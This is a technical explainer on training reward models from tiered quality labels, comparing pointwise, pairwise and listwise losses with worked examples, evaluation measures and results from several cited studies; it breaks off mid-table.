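# Training reward models on tiered quality labels: pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses compared

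## Reward models, quality tiers and three ways to learn from them

A reward model scores the quality of an answer to a prompt with a single number. Developers use these scores to train a language model, or to choose among its outputs, on tasks where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. The score is usually written r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y is the answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard way to build a reward model, which is to add a small linear layer to a language model. The layer turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into the score.

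The scores have two main uses. The first is reinforcement learning, where the language model being trained (the policy) writes answers to a batch of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely. A penalty usually keeps the policy close to a frozen copy of the model it started from.

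In best-of-N selection, the language model writes N answers to one prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The language model's weights don't change. *ACECODER* (Zeng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model for computer programs and used it to select answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open language model. The language model's average score on a group of coding benchmarks was 40.9 with a single answer per question and 49.3 when the reward model chose among 64. Always choosing the best of the same 64 answers would have scored 72.3, so the reward model achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain.

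Best-of-N depends only on which answer scores highest. Unless the algorithm rescales the scores, reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart they are, because each score's distance from the average sets the size of the update. A reward model can therefore be good enough for one use and poor for the other.

### Where tiered labels come from

The simplest training label records which of two answers is better. Many datasets provide more information by sorting answers into ordered quality tiers, with no ranking among answers in the same tier. A candidate set consists of several labeled answers to one prompt that the reward model scores together.

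Human raters are the most familiar source. Lambert gives a typical five-point scale, on which 5 means the answer is correct, clear and notably helpful, and 1 means it is incorrect or unhelpful. A thumbs-up button gives two tiers. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers a model that handles images and text, describes annotators who compared several sampled answers on a five-level scale.

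*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) deals with labels for how much better one answer is than another. Unlike quality tiers, these labels describe a pair and don't grade either answer on its own. "Much better" may describe an excellent answer compared with a good one, or a fair answer compared with a terrible one.

For code, tests can supply the grades. Zeng and colleagues had a language model invent test cases for each programming question, filtered out the faulty ones, and ran 16 sampled programs per question against the remainder, about 16 tests on average. The share of tests that a program passes is a grade between 0 and 1. They did not trust small differences in it. A pair of programs entered the training data only if

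- the better program passed more than 80% of the tests,
- its pass rate was more than 40 percentage points above the other's, and
- the other program passed at least something, because a pass rate of zero often came from a small syntax error or a missing package.

About 46,600 questions yielded at least one such pair. Finer grades don't guarantee a better signal in this domain either. *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026) compared partial pass rates with an all-or-nothing reward and found no consistent gain from partial credit, though it used the pass rate directly as the reward, without a reward model.

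User reactions are even cheaper to collect, but messier. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) uses what users wrote after each answer in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, about 82% expressed no view of the answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive. Peng and colleagues used a language model to sort the reactions into five levels of satisfaction, dropped the neutral level, and kept about 186,000 answers graded from 1 (explicit rejection) to 4 (explicit satisfaction). Some of the negative reactions were unfair, since users also complain when a model rightly refuses a request. Peng and colleagues corrected only about 572 of these labels, but without the correction, the smaller of their two reward models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% on a test of whether it scores proper refusals higher.

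These labels also come from conversations with only one answer to each message, so a method that compares answers to the same prompt has nothing to compare.

The last source is answers deliberately written to be good or bad. Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, built sets of five explanations for why one sentence does or does not follow from another. A person wrote the best one, and templates produced the other four: a good one, a bare one, one with the wrong conclusion, and a nonsensical one about penguins. Each tier has its own range of numerical scores, and neighbouring ranges overlap (0.70 to 1.00 for the top tier, 0.50 to 0.85 for the next) to imitate disagreement among raters. This method produces complete candidate sets with very little work, but the reward model may learn to recognise the templates. The *Seed1.5-VL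 Technical Report* cites several studies in which reward models trained on deliberately flawed answers generalised badly for a similar reason, having learned the regular differences between edited and original text.

### Pointwise, pairwise and listwise losses

Training adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. The three families of losses below come from research on web search, where engineers trained models to rank documents for a query. They differ in how many answers each term of the loss uses.

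- A pointwise loss uses one answer's score and that answer's own label. It is small when the score predicts the grade. Peng and colleagues trained their reward models this way, which suits data with one answer per prompt.
- A pairwise loss uses the difference between two answers' scores. It is small when the better answer scores well above the worse one. Zeng and colleagues used such a loss. Adding the same constant to every score leaves it unchanged.
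- A listwise loss uses the scores of a whole candidate set jointly. Lambert's example is the reward model behind Starling, an early family of open chat models, whose training data ranked several answers to each prompt.

Tiered answers can be used to train a reward model with a pointwise, pairwise or listwise loss. Grades imply pairs, and pairs between all the tiers imply the order of the tiers, but the grades cannot be recovered from the pairs. In practice, much of the information in the grades is discarded. Lambert reports that the most common treatment of graded data is to reduce it to a chosen and a rejected answer, and that one popular recipe pairs the highest-rated answer with a random lower-rated one.

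### A training loss is not a judging format

"Pointwise", "pairwise" and "listwise" can also describe what a finished reward model takes as input, whatever loss trained it. *IRPM* (2026) uses the terms to classify generative reward models, which are language models that write their verdict as text, by how they assign scores. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, likewise calls a model "pairwise" if it takes two answers and returns the better one.

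*RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, includes both pointwise and listwise judges. Its pointwise judge gives one answer a whole number from 1 to 10. Its listwise judge sees four answers in one prompt, shuffled so that position does not favour any of them, and ranks them from best to worst. The ranks are then converted to scores from 4 down to 1. Listwise judging is attractive partly because it needs fewer calls than pairwise judging. *RewardAnything* (2025) points out that ten answers make 45 pairs, whereas a listwise judge handles all ten in a single call.

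With a listwise training loss, the model still computes each score from the prompt and one answer, without reading the other candidates. Only the loss combines the candidates' scores, so the trained model can score an answer on its own. *GRAM* (2025) makes the same observation about ordinary pairwise training, where the loss compares two answers but the resulting model can score any single one.

Some designs combine written reasoning with scalar scores. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a language model reads the prompt with all its candidates and writes out reasoning, a second model turns this into one score per candidate, and a listwise loss trains the system. But most of the debate about losses concerns models that score answers one at a time, and results for judges do not necessarily apply to these models. *RRC* (2026) found that generative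 reward models clearly beat conventional scoring models at ranking answers, yet brought only marginal improvements when their scores were used for reinforcement learning. The paper suggests this is because generative reward models are trained to express comparisons, and the probabilities behind those comparisons make poor scores.

### One example and four measures

We use one example for all the losses. A rater has sorted four answers to the same prompt into three tiers, with a at the top, b and c in the middle, and d at the bottom.

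| Answer | Grade | Current model score |
|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 1 | 1 |
| c | 1 | 0.5 |
| d | 0 | 0 |

The grades imply five ordered pairs: a over b, a over c, a over d, b over d, and c over d. They do not order b and c, so scoring those two 0.5 apart is neither right nor wrong as an ordering.

**Pairwise accuracy** is the share of ordered pairs in which the better answer has the higher score. The current scores get all five pairs right, while guessing would get half right on average. *CodeScaler* (2026) reports this measure for a reward model that scores programs. Given one correct and one incorrect program, the model scored the correct one higher 87.9% of the time. On the separate task of picking the best program from a whole group, the top-scoring program was correct 79.8% of the time.

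**NDCG** (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives most weight to the top of the list. Sort the answers by score, divide each grade by log₂(i + 1), where i is the answer's position, and add up the results. Then divide by the sum for the best possible order. In the example the best order gives

2/1 + 1/1.585 + 1/2 + 0/2.322 = 3.131.

The current scores produce exactly this order, so their NDCG is 1. If a and b swapped scores, the sum would be

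1/1 + 2/1.585 + 1/2 + 0/2.322 = 2.762,

and the NDCG 2.762/3.131 = 0.88. A swap of c and d, at the bottom, costs much less and leaves 0.98. Some authors replace the grade in the formula by 2^grade − 1, which makes mistakes about the best answers more expensive: the swap of a and b then gives 0.82. "NDCG@5" means that only the first five positions count.

**Spearman correlation** compares the ranks of the scores with the ranks of the labels, on a scale from −1 to 1. Tied answers share an average rank, so b and c both have a label rank of 2.5. With tiered data, these ties can keep the correlation below 1 even when the scores order the tiers correctly. The current scores do order them correctly, but the correlation is only 0.95 because b and c have different scores.

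**The separation ratio**, which Bailleux and colleagues use, is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the true scores. Here it is 0.740/0.707, or 1.05.

The measures react quite differently to the same change:

| Change to the current scores | Pairwise accuracy | NDCG | Spearman | Separation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Swap a and b | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
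| Swap c and d | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.05 |
| Reverse the whole order | 0.00 | 0.64 | −0.95 | 1.05 |
| Divide every score by ten | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.10 |

As the table shows, a completely reversed list of four still has an NDCG of 0.64, so a published value of 0.8 on short lists is less impressive than it sounds. The separation ratio does not measure order, so it is the same for the reversed scores as for the correct ones. Dividing the scores by ten makes the ratio much worse but does not change any ranking measure.

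Researchers disagree about whether a model learns more from a loss over the whole list than from the pairs that the list implies. They also disagree about whether single-answer losses squeeze scores into a narrow band and, if so, whether a wider spread helps the reinforcement learning that follows. Finally, they disagree about how much the conclusions on these questions change when the labels are noisy, or so coarse that many answers share a tier.

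## The case for predicting each answer's grade

A grade places an answer on a scale that applies to every prompt. Supporters of pointwise losses want the reward model to learn that scale, so that a 3 means the same for a poem as for a tax question. Pairwise training doesn't guarantee this. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) points out that a score of −14.5 from a pairwise-trained model is meaningful only when compared with the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

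Adding the same constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt does not change a pairwise loss, and the constant can be different for each prompt. Similarities between prompts may keep a real model's scores roughly comparable from one prompt to the next, but the loss does not enforce this.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives examples of how scores can mislead when compared across questions. A pairwise-trained model gave −1.12 to a correct answer to a grammar question and −0.39 to a wrong answer about exponents, so a rule that rejects everything below −1 would discard the correct answer and keep the wrong one. A model whose training also used quality tiers gave the same two answers 8.14 and 2.05 on a nine-point scale. These examples are hand-picked, but any system that filters answers by score could have the same problem.

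Thresholds are useful in best-of-N selection too. If all N answers are poor, a system that selects by a purely relative score still returns one of them, whereas a rule such as "reject below 2" lets it discard them all. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) lists thresholding and filtering among the advantages of what it calls "pointwise" reward models, which score one image at a time. Its own model learns from pairs, however, so the loss doesn't fix what any score means.

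Pointwise losses also need only one labelled answer per prompt, which suits the feedback people give without being asked. Wang and colleagues observe that a restaurant review usually describes one restaurant and rarely compares it with another.

Finally, order alone leaves out how much an improvement matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) proved in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm that uses only the order of answers can always find the language model its developer would prefer. Suppose one candidate model corrects dangerous medical advice on one prompt, and another polishes the wording on two. Counting wins favours the second. Asking more raters would not help, because nearly everyone would choose the improved answer in all three cases.

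The proof supports recording how much better one answer is than another, but it doesn't show that grades measure this well. Whitfill and Slocum asked labellers how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, which is still a comparison. They reject ordinary five-point grades for this purpose because a 5 is not five times as good as a 1.

### Squared-error regression

The simplest pointwise loss treats the grade as a number and penalises the squared distance from it. For n answers with scores sᵢ and grades gᵢ,

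L = (1/n) Σᵢ (sᵢ − gᵢ)².

In the four-answer example, the scores are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and the grades are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Only c's score differs from its grade, so the squared-error loss is 0.5²/4 = 0.0625. Training would raise c's score until it equalled b's, whereas a pairwise loss has no term comparing b with c. Adding 10 to every score would keep the order correct but increase the squared-error loss to 97.56.

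Raters may disagree about an answer, so let G be the grade that a random rater gives it and m the average of those grades. For any score s,

E[(s − G)²] = (s − m)² + Var(G).

The last term does not depend on s, so the best score is m. A model flexible enough to score each input independently therefore minimises the loss by predicting the average grade for each prompt and answer. If half the raters give an answer 2 and the other half give it 0, its best score is 1, the same as for an answer that everyone grades 1. This averaging is one reason some researchers suspect that single-answer losses squeeze scores together.

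An average makes sense only if the steps between tiers are equal. Suppose every rater gives answer p a 1, while 40% give answer q a 2 and the rest give it a 0. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so p ranks higher. If we instead number the tiers 0, 1 and 5, because we think excellent answers are far more valuable than middling ones, q's average becomes 2 and q ranks higher. The order of the tiers hasn't changed, so the ranking of the two answers depends on the numbers chosen for the tiers.

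*A brief introduction on latent variable based ordinal regression models* (2023) describes two more problems with fitting ordinary linear regression to ordered survey answers. The method assumes that responses vary equally everywhere on the scale, which is often false, and it can predict values outside the scale.

Despite these problems, a model that predicts grades accurately will also compare answers accurately. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) proves that reducing the squared error also reduces an upper bound on the error in pairwise comparisons. The proof uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that one answer beats another is σ(difference in scores), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so if two scores are wrong by e₁ and e₂, the predicted probability is wrong by at most (|e₁| + |e₂|)/4.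 For b and c this limit is 0.125, and the actual error is 0.122.

The guarantee works in one direction only, because scores can be in the right order and still be far from the grades. Even small errors can reverse the order of two answers that are nearly equal in quality.

### Ordinal regression

Ordinal regression uses the order of the tiers but does not assume equal steps. The standard derivation imagines that a rater perceives an answer's quality as s + ε, where s is the model's score and ε is random noise with a logistic distribution. The rater gives a grade above k if the perceived quality exceeds a cut point θₖ. Then

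P(G > k) = P(ε > θₖ − s) = σ(s − θₖ).

Three tiers need two cut points, which the model learns along with the scores. Suppose it learns cut points of 0 and 2.5. Answer b has a score of 1, so its grade is at least 1 with probability σ(1 − 0) = 0.73 and is 2 with probability σ(1 − 2.5) = 0.18. Its chances of grades 0, 1 and 2 are therefore 0.27, 0.55 and 0.18.

The usual training loss treats each cut point as a separate yes-or-no prediction:

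L = −Σₖ [1(g > k) log P(G > k) + 1(g ≤ k) log(1 − P(G > k))],

where 1(·) equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For b, whose grade is 1, this gives −log 0.73 − log 0.82 = 0.51. A close relative, the cumulative-link loss, is minus the logarithm of the probability of the observed grade, here 0.60. Numbering the tiers 0, 1 and 5 would change neither loss.

Pedregosa, Bach and Gramfort (2014), in *On the Consistency of Ordinal Regression Methods*, showed that common losses of this kind are consistent, meaning that with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, minimising them also minimises the average distance between predicted and true grades. They also designed a threshold loss for squared error, which did better than plain least squares on seven of nine datasets. *Beyond Binary Preferences* applies the same method to the difference between two answers' scores, which makes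 it pairwise.

### WildReward: grades from real conversations

Peng and colleagues trained WildReward with the threshold loss on their 186,000 answers, each with one of four levels of user satisfaction. They fine-tuned two open language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, for a single pass through the data. For each answer, the model predicts the probabilities that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

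R = 1 + P(G > 1) + P(G > 2) + P(G > 3),

which is the expected grade. Equal steps therefore return when the model computes its score, even though the loss did not assume them. If the model learned all three probabilities perfectly, R would be the same average grade that squared-error regression aims for.

Peng and colleagues compared WildReward with eight existing reward models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, most of them trained on preference pairs. The figures are percentages, and the right-hand column gives the best score among the eight on each test.

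| Benchmark | WildReward, 8 billion | Best of the eight others |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| RM-Bench, easy | 83.5 | 92.2 |
| RM-Bench, normal | 78.4 | 80.0 |
| RM-Bench, hard | 69.7 | 62.8 |
| PPE, human preference | 62.5 | 64.6 |
| PPE, correctness | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| JudgeBench | 66.0 | 70.2 |

WildReward's one large lead is on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether style or length can mislead a reward model. Peng and colleagues suggest that it does well there because users complain about long answers that are wrong. But the models also differ in training data and base model, so the table can't isolate the effect of the loss.

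A second test addresses the claim that grades are comparable across prompts. Peng and colleagues took 948 answers from different conversations, each with a positive or negative user reaction, and measured how often reward models scored a positive one above a negative one. WildReward did much better than the pairwise-trained models, as the pointwise argument predicts. But it had an advantage, because the test came from the same collection of conversations as its training data, and much the same procedure produced both sets of labels.

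WildReward's score gaps are also a good guide to how often it is right. After Peng and colleagues rescaled the gaps into probabilities, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.76% on average, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM, one of the eight other models. The gap exceeded 0.2 in about half the pairs, and WildReward ordered 87% of those correctly.

Peng and colleagues then used WildReward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with online direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on pairs of better and worse answers. WildReward scored eight new answers to each prompt, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair. The trained model's average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when ArmoRM chose the pairs. This procedure uses only the order of answers within a prompt, so it does not test whether an absolute scale helps. Peng and colleagues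 did not try reinforcement learning, because of its cost.

### Predicting a distribution over grades

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* introduces the Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model (OPRM), which predicts a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. It needs no extra output layer because a language model already assigns a probability to each possible next token. OPRM takes the probabilities of the nine digits and rescales them to add up to 1. The score is the average of the nine ratings, weighted by these probabilities.

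OPRM's basic training uses only pairs. If p_c(i) is the probability that the preferred answer has rating i, and p_r(j) the probability that the rejected answer has rating j, training maximises

P(preferred answer rates higher) = Σᵢ p_c(i) Σ_{j<i} p_r(j).

If the preferred answer is equally likely to be rated 7 or 8, and the rejected answer 6 or 7, the probability that the preferred answer is rated higher is 0.75. It would still be 0.75 if all the ratings were five points lower, so this loss is relative, like any other pairwise loss. Only the prompt, which describes 1–3 as bad, 4–6 as normal and 7–9 as good, links the ratings to a fixed standard.

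The absolute part comes from Region Flooding Tuning, which adds tier labels. Its first step counts only ratings inside each answer's labelled range. If the preferred answer is "good" and the rejected one "normal", every permitted rating of the first is above every permitted rating of the second, so the formula simplifies to

P = p_c(7, 8 or 9) × p_r(4, 5 or 6).

The loss is −log P, which splits into one term for each answer, so for pairs from different tiers the first step is ordinary pointwise training. However, the loss doesn't fall when a "good" answer's rating moves from 7 to 9. The second step, "flooding", extends the permitted combinations of ratings from a square to a triangle. The loss then rewards pushing the two ratings apart again, but it constrains their absolute values less tightly.

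The tier labels made the ratings more meaningful. On 100 excellent and 100 poor answers that experts selected, the 32-billion-parameter model with tier labels put most excellent answers between 7 and 9 and most poor ones between 1 and 3. Without the labels, the model mostly put the answers on the correct side of 5. The tier labels also cut its calibration error on RewardBench from 10.6% to 5.2%.

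Accuracy improved much less. Across four benchmarks, adding tier labels changed the average score of the four model sizes by −0.1, −0.3, −0.3 and +0.7 points. Scores for picking correct answers rose by 1.1 to 2.1 points, but RewardBench scores fell at every size. The paper attributes this to noise in the labels, which came from GPT-4o and were manually corrected mainly for mathematics and code. In a separate test, a model trained only to classify answers into the three tiers averaged 70.6, compared with 73.9 for the version trained on both pairs and tiers. The 32-billion-parameter model trained on pairs alone had averaged 74.2. These tier labels therefore could not replace pairs for ranking answers, and adding them to pairs did not raise the average score at this size.

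Tier labels helped more when people made them carefully. Six experts labelled 31,000 role-playing examples, and the paper compared OPRM with the standard Bradley-Terry loss and a weighted version. The weighted version multiplied each pair's loss by 1 if the answers shared a tier, by 3 if their tiers were adjacent, and by 10 if one was good and the other bad. The paper calls these weights "margins", though they don't set a minimum gap between the scores. The results below average four measures, three of which depend on whether the highest- or lowest-scoring answer belongs to the right tier.

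| Training loss | Role-play data only | With general preference pairs added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, weights 1, 3 and 10 | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| OPRM, pairs only | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| OPRM with Region Flooding Tuning | 65.4 | 70.2 |

The weighted loss is the fairest comparison because it also uses the tiers. Region Flooding Tuning beat it by 1.2 points on the role-play data and by 2.3 on the mixture. On the mixture, the lead in pairwise accuracy alone was only 0.5 points, so most of the benefit came from putting answers from the right tier at the top and bottom of the list.

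### Raters who use the scale differently

The main objection to pointwise training is that grades depend on who gives them. A strict rater gives a 1 where a lenient one gives a 2. If one rater compares two answers, their strictness affects both and cancels out. It doesn't cancel out when the rater labels a single answer, so if a strict rater labels most of the coding prompts, the reward model will learn that coding answers are worse than other answers.

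Statistical models can correct for part of this. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies Rasch measurement to language models that act as raters. This method estimates each rater's severity on the same scale as the items they rate. The equivalent in ordinal regression is to subtract a severity term for each rater from the score before comparing it with the cut points. This works only if the data can separate harsh raters from bad answers, for instance because several raters graded the same answers. Sometimes the problem is the scale itself. *Rating the Raters* cites a hate-speech dataset whose makers reduced one question's response options from five to two after finding that people did not use the five as intended.

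Using many raters also helps. When Peng and colleagues trained on datasets of equal size, the ones with ten times as many users consistently produced better reward models.

The second part of the objection is that answers with equal grades can still differ in quality. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 and direct comparisons for 500 pairs of answers. The ratings were equal for 40.8% of the pairs, but in about two thirds of those, people who compared the answers directly preferred one of them. When both methods produced a winner, the winners differed roughly a third of the time. Some of this is ordinary disagreement between people, who agreed on only 62.7% of comparisons.

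This is a good reason to collect comparisons as well as grades, and some datasets, such as HelpSteer2-Preference, contain both. It is a weaker argument against pointwise losses when tiers are the only labels available, because a pairwise loss can't learn the order of two answers in the same tier from those labels either. However, a pairwise loss lets the two answers' scores differ, while a pointwise loss pushes them toward the same value.

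It is also unclear how many of these preferences reflect quality. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) used language models to judge answers that followed formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. Judges that graded the answers separately gave them equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases, while judges that compared them declared a tie in only 2% to 7%, although they were allowed to. In another of the paper's experiments, making the losing answer more assertive, wordy or flattering reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts and 9% of verdicts based on separate grades. These results concern AI judges, and separate grading may miss small differences that matter.

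Bansal and colleagues used labels from GPT-3.5 to train two reward models, one with squared error on ratings and the other with a pairwise loss on comparisons. Each then selected the best of 64 answers from a small language model. Which reward model did better depended on how people judged the selected answers. When people compared them with a stronger model's answers, the small model's win rate rose from 33.9% to 39.2% with the ratings-trained reward model and to 45.1% with the comparison-trained one. When people graded each answer separately, the ratings-trained model had a slight advantage, with a gain of 5.0 points compared with 4.3 for the other.

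Wang and colleagues use only two grades, which avoids arguments over what separates a 3 from a 4. Each label records whether an answer meets one named criterion, such as accuracy or readability. A language model extracted the criteria from written human feedback, and the researchers kept only those the annotators agreed on, about 100,000 out of 1.2 million. Their reward model predicts "Yes" or "No" for a prompt, an answer and a criterion, and its score is the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No".

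The yes-or-no model scored 83.6 on RM-Bench and 76.3 on JudgeBench. A Bradley-Terry model trained on similar data, with the same prompts and answers, scored 78.5 and 68.9. However, the yes-or-no model also received a criterion chosen to suit each category of test question. A version that learned only whether answers were helpful scored 79.9 and 71.4, only 1.4 and 2.5 points ahead of the Bradley-Terry model.

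## The case for comparing answers in pairs

Pairwise losses train a reward model to score the better of two answers higher, without fitting the scores to a common scale as pointwise losses do. Supporters of pairwise losses argue that people apply such a scale unreliably, and that choosing between answers to the same prompt doesn't require one.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), annotators judged aesthetic quality both by grading single items from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two. Rankings based on one annotator's comparisons correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for rankings based on grades. Annotators also used the grading scale very differently, with average grades from 2.30 to 3.65 and shares of extreme grades (1 or 5) from 10% to 81%. Their habits differed in comparisons too, where some never declared a tie and one did so in about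 a quarter of cases. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) adds that one person's grading scale can shift from day to day, even after careful training.

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) found that a single grade was often much noisier than a single comparison. But a comparison carries less information, so it must be less noisy to be more useful. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) studied how much less noisy it must be, for equal numbers of judgements and normally distributed errors. If two grades have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the difference between them has an error with standard deviation √2·σ. One direct comparison of the same two answers is more reliable if the standard deviation of its error is below √2·σ. If the true difference is 1 and every judgement has a normally distributed error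 with standard deviation 1, two grades give the right order 76% of the time and one comparison 84%.

This argument supports collecting comparisons from raters. It doesn't show that pairs derived from grades are better than the grades themselves, because converting grades to pairs can't add information. Tiered labels already contain the raters' errors before they are converted.

Pairs derived from grades still cancel out a rater's strictness, but only if one rater grades the whole candidate set. In our example, a harsher rater who graded all four answers one tier lower would produce the same five pairs, provided the scale had a tier below the lowest grade used.

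### The Bradley-Terry loss

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the standard pairwise model from an assumption about raters. Let an answer's true quality be r, and let a rater perceive it as r + b, where b is that rater's bias towards the answer. The rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 if

r₁ + b₁ > r₂ + b₂, or equivalently r₁ − r₂ > b₂ − b₁.

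Any bias that affects both answers equally cancels here. If the remaining difference in bias follows a standard logistic distribution, then

P(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂),

which is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution would give the closely related Thurstone model instead.

Training looks for scores that make the observed preferences as probable as possible. For a preferred answer with score s_w and a rejected one with score s_l, this means minimising

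L = −log σ(s_w − s_l) = log(1 + e^−(s_w − s_l)).

The four-answer example has scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and 0, and its grades imply five pairs:

| Pair | Score gap | Loss | Push to widen the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| a over c | 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.182 |
| a over d | 2 | 0.127 | 0.119 |
| b over d | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| c over d | 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.378 |
| Sum | | 1.429 | |

The last column shows the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(gap). It is largest for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or only barely ranks correctly, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes as an implicit focus on hard examples.

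Adding up the pushes on each answer's score shows how training would move it next. Answer a moves up with a force of 0.571, c moves up with 0.195, and d moves down with 0.766. Answer b stays where it is, because its comparison with a pushes it down exactly as hard as its comparison with d pushes it up. Answer c moves towards b even though the loss has no term comparing them, because both are compared with the same answers, a and d, and the loss is smallest for each of them halfway between those two.

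Adding 10 to every score leaves the total at 1.429, because any constant k added to the scores of all of a prompt's answers cancels out: (s_w + k) − (s_l + k) = s_w − s_l. Sun and colleagues prove that, given enough comparisons and a smooth enough true reward, a neural network trained with this loss recovers the true reward up to an additive constant.

For many purposes, the missing constant k does not matter. Best-of-N selection compares answers to the same prompt, so k shifts all their scores equally. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each, which removes k. But k matters for filters that apply one threshold to every prompt.

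Comparing answers to different prompts would fix the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 simulated annotations, and their reward models selected better answers than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the answers to each prompt were similar in quality. However, the annotations came from another reward model, and people may find it much harder to say whether a poem is better than an explanation of a tax rule. Also, if the pairs came from tiers that different raters had assigned, differences in the raters' strictness would no longer cancel out.

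### Why the score gaps keep growing

The loss also leaves the size of the gaps open. The example's scores already order the tiers correctly, so multiplying them all by the same number widens every gap in the right direction:

| Scores multiplied by | Total loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.429 |
| 2 | 0.634 |
| 5 | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.007 |

The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores minimizes it. In practice, the spread of the scores depends on when training stops and on any penalty for large weights or scores. A gap of 3 from one reward model may therefore not mean the same as a gap of 3 from another.

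Disagreement among raters would limit how far the gaps between scores grow. If 80% of raters prefer one answer to another and the data include all their votes, the loss is smallest at a gap of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. But comparisons drawn from a single set of grades are always consistent, since if a is above b and b is above d, then a is above d. With such data, only conflicts between similar examples, which the model can't fit separately, limit the gaps.

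In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 2 billion parameters on 32,768 pairs without ties and compared its predictions with the preference probabilities of a much larger reward model. Its average log loss was 6.48, whereas predicting 50% every time would have given 0.69. The log loss on a pair can exceed the gap between the two answers' scores by at most 0.69, so the gaps must have averaged at least 5.8. Yet the model ordered 93.6% of held-out pairs correctly. When ties made up a quarter of the training pairs, the log loss fell to 0.60, but accuracy rose by only about one percentage point.

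### Margins, weights and soft labels

Plain pairs also discard the distance between tiers. In the example, the loss treats "a over d" exactly like "a over b", although d is two tiers below a and b only one. Training with this loss would put the scores of b and c halfway between those of a and d, even if raters thought the middle tier was nearly as good as the top one.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* reviews three common repairs, which developers designed for labels such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". Writing Δ for the score gap, they are:

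- **A margin**, −log σ(Δ − m). The developers of Llama 2 experimented with margins from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better".
- **A weight**, −w log σ(Δ). The HelpSteer2-Preference researchers used weights of 1, 2 and 3. The weights of 1, 3 and 10 in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* follow the same idea.
- **A soft label**, −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log σ(−Δ), which treats a preference as a probability. Typical values of p run from 0.65 for the weakest preference to 0.95 for the strongest.

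For the pair a over d, with its current gap of 2, they have these effects:

| Loss | Value | Push to widen the gap | Gap at which the push ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0.127 | 0.119 | None |
| Margin of 2 | 0.693 | 0.500 | None |
| Weight of 2 | 0.254 | 0.238 | None |
| Soft label of 0.95 | 0.227 | 0.069 | 2.94 |

Only the soft label gives the score gap a target, at log(0.95/0.05). A margin or a weight makes the gap grow faster, but with consistent labels the loss keeps falling however wide the gap becomes. How well the final scores reflect the distances between tiers therefore depends partly on when training stops.

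With all three repairs, someone has to choose the numbers. *ResponseRank* (2025) avoids this by ranking the comparisons by strength. The model learns that the gap between a and d should be larger than the gap between a and b, without anyone specifying how much larger. If the strength of a comparison is unknown, the method reduces to the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

An early test suggested that changing the loss brought little benefit. *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, October 2024) reported results for eight losses on the same 27-billion-parameter model, trained on about 80,000 pairs. The plain Bradley-Terry version led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time.

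| Training loss | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 93.8 |
| Bradley-Terry with rescaled gaps | 93.7 |
| Focal loss (extra weight on hard pairs) | 93.6 |
| Focal loss with a penalty for near-ties | 93.4 |
| Hinge loss (no push beyond a fixed gap) | 93.3 |
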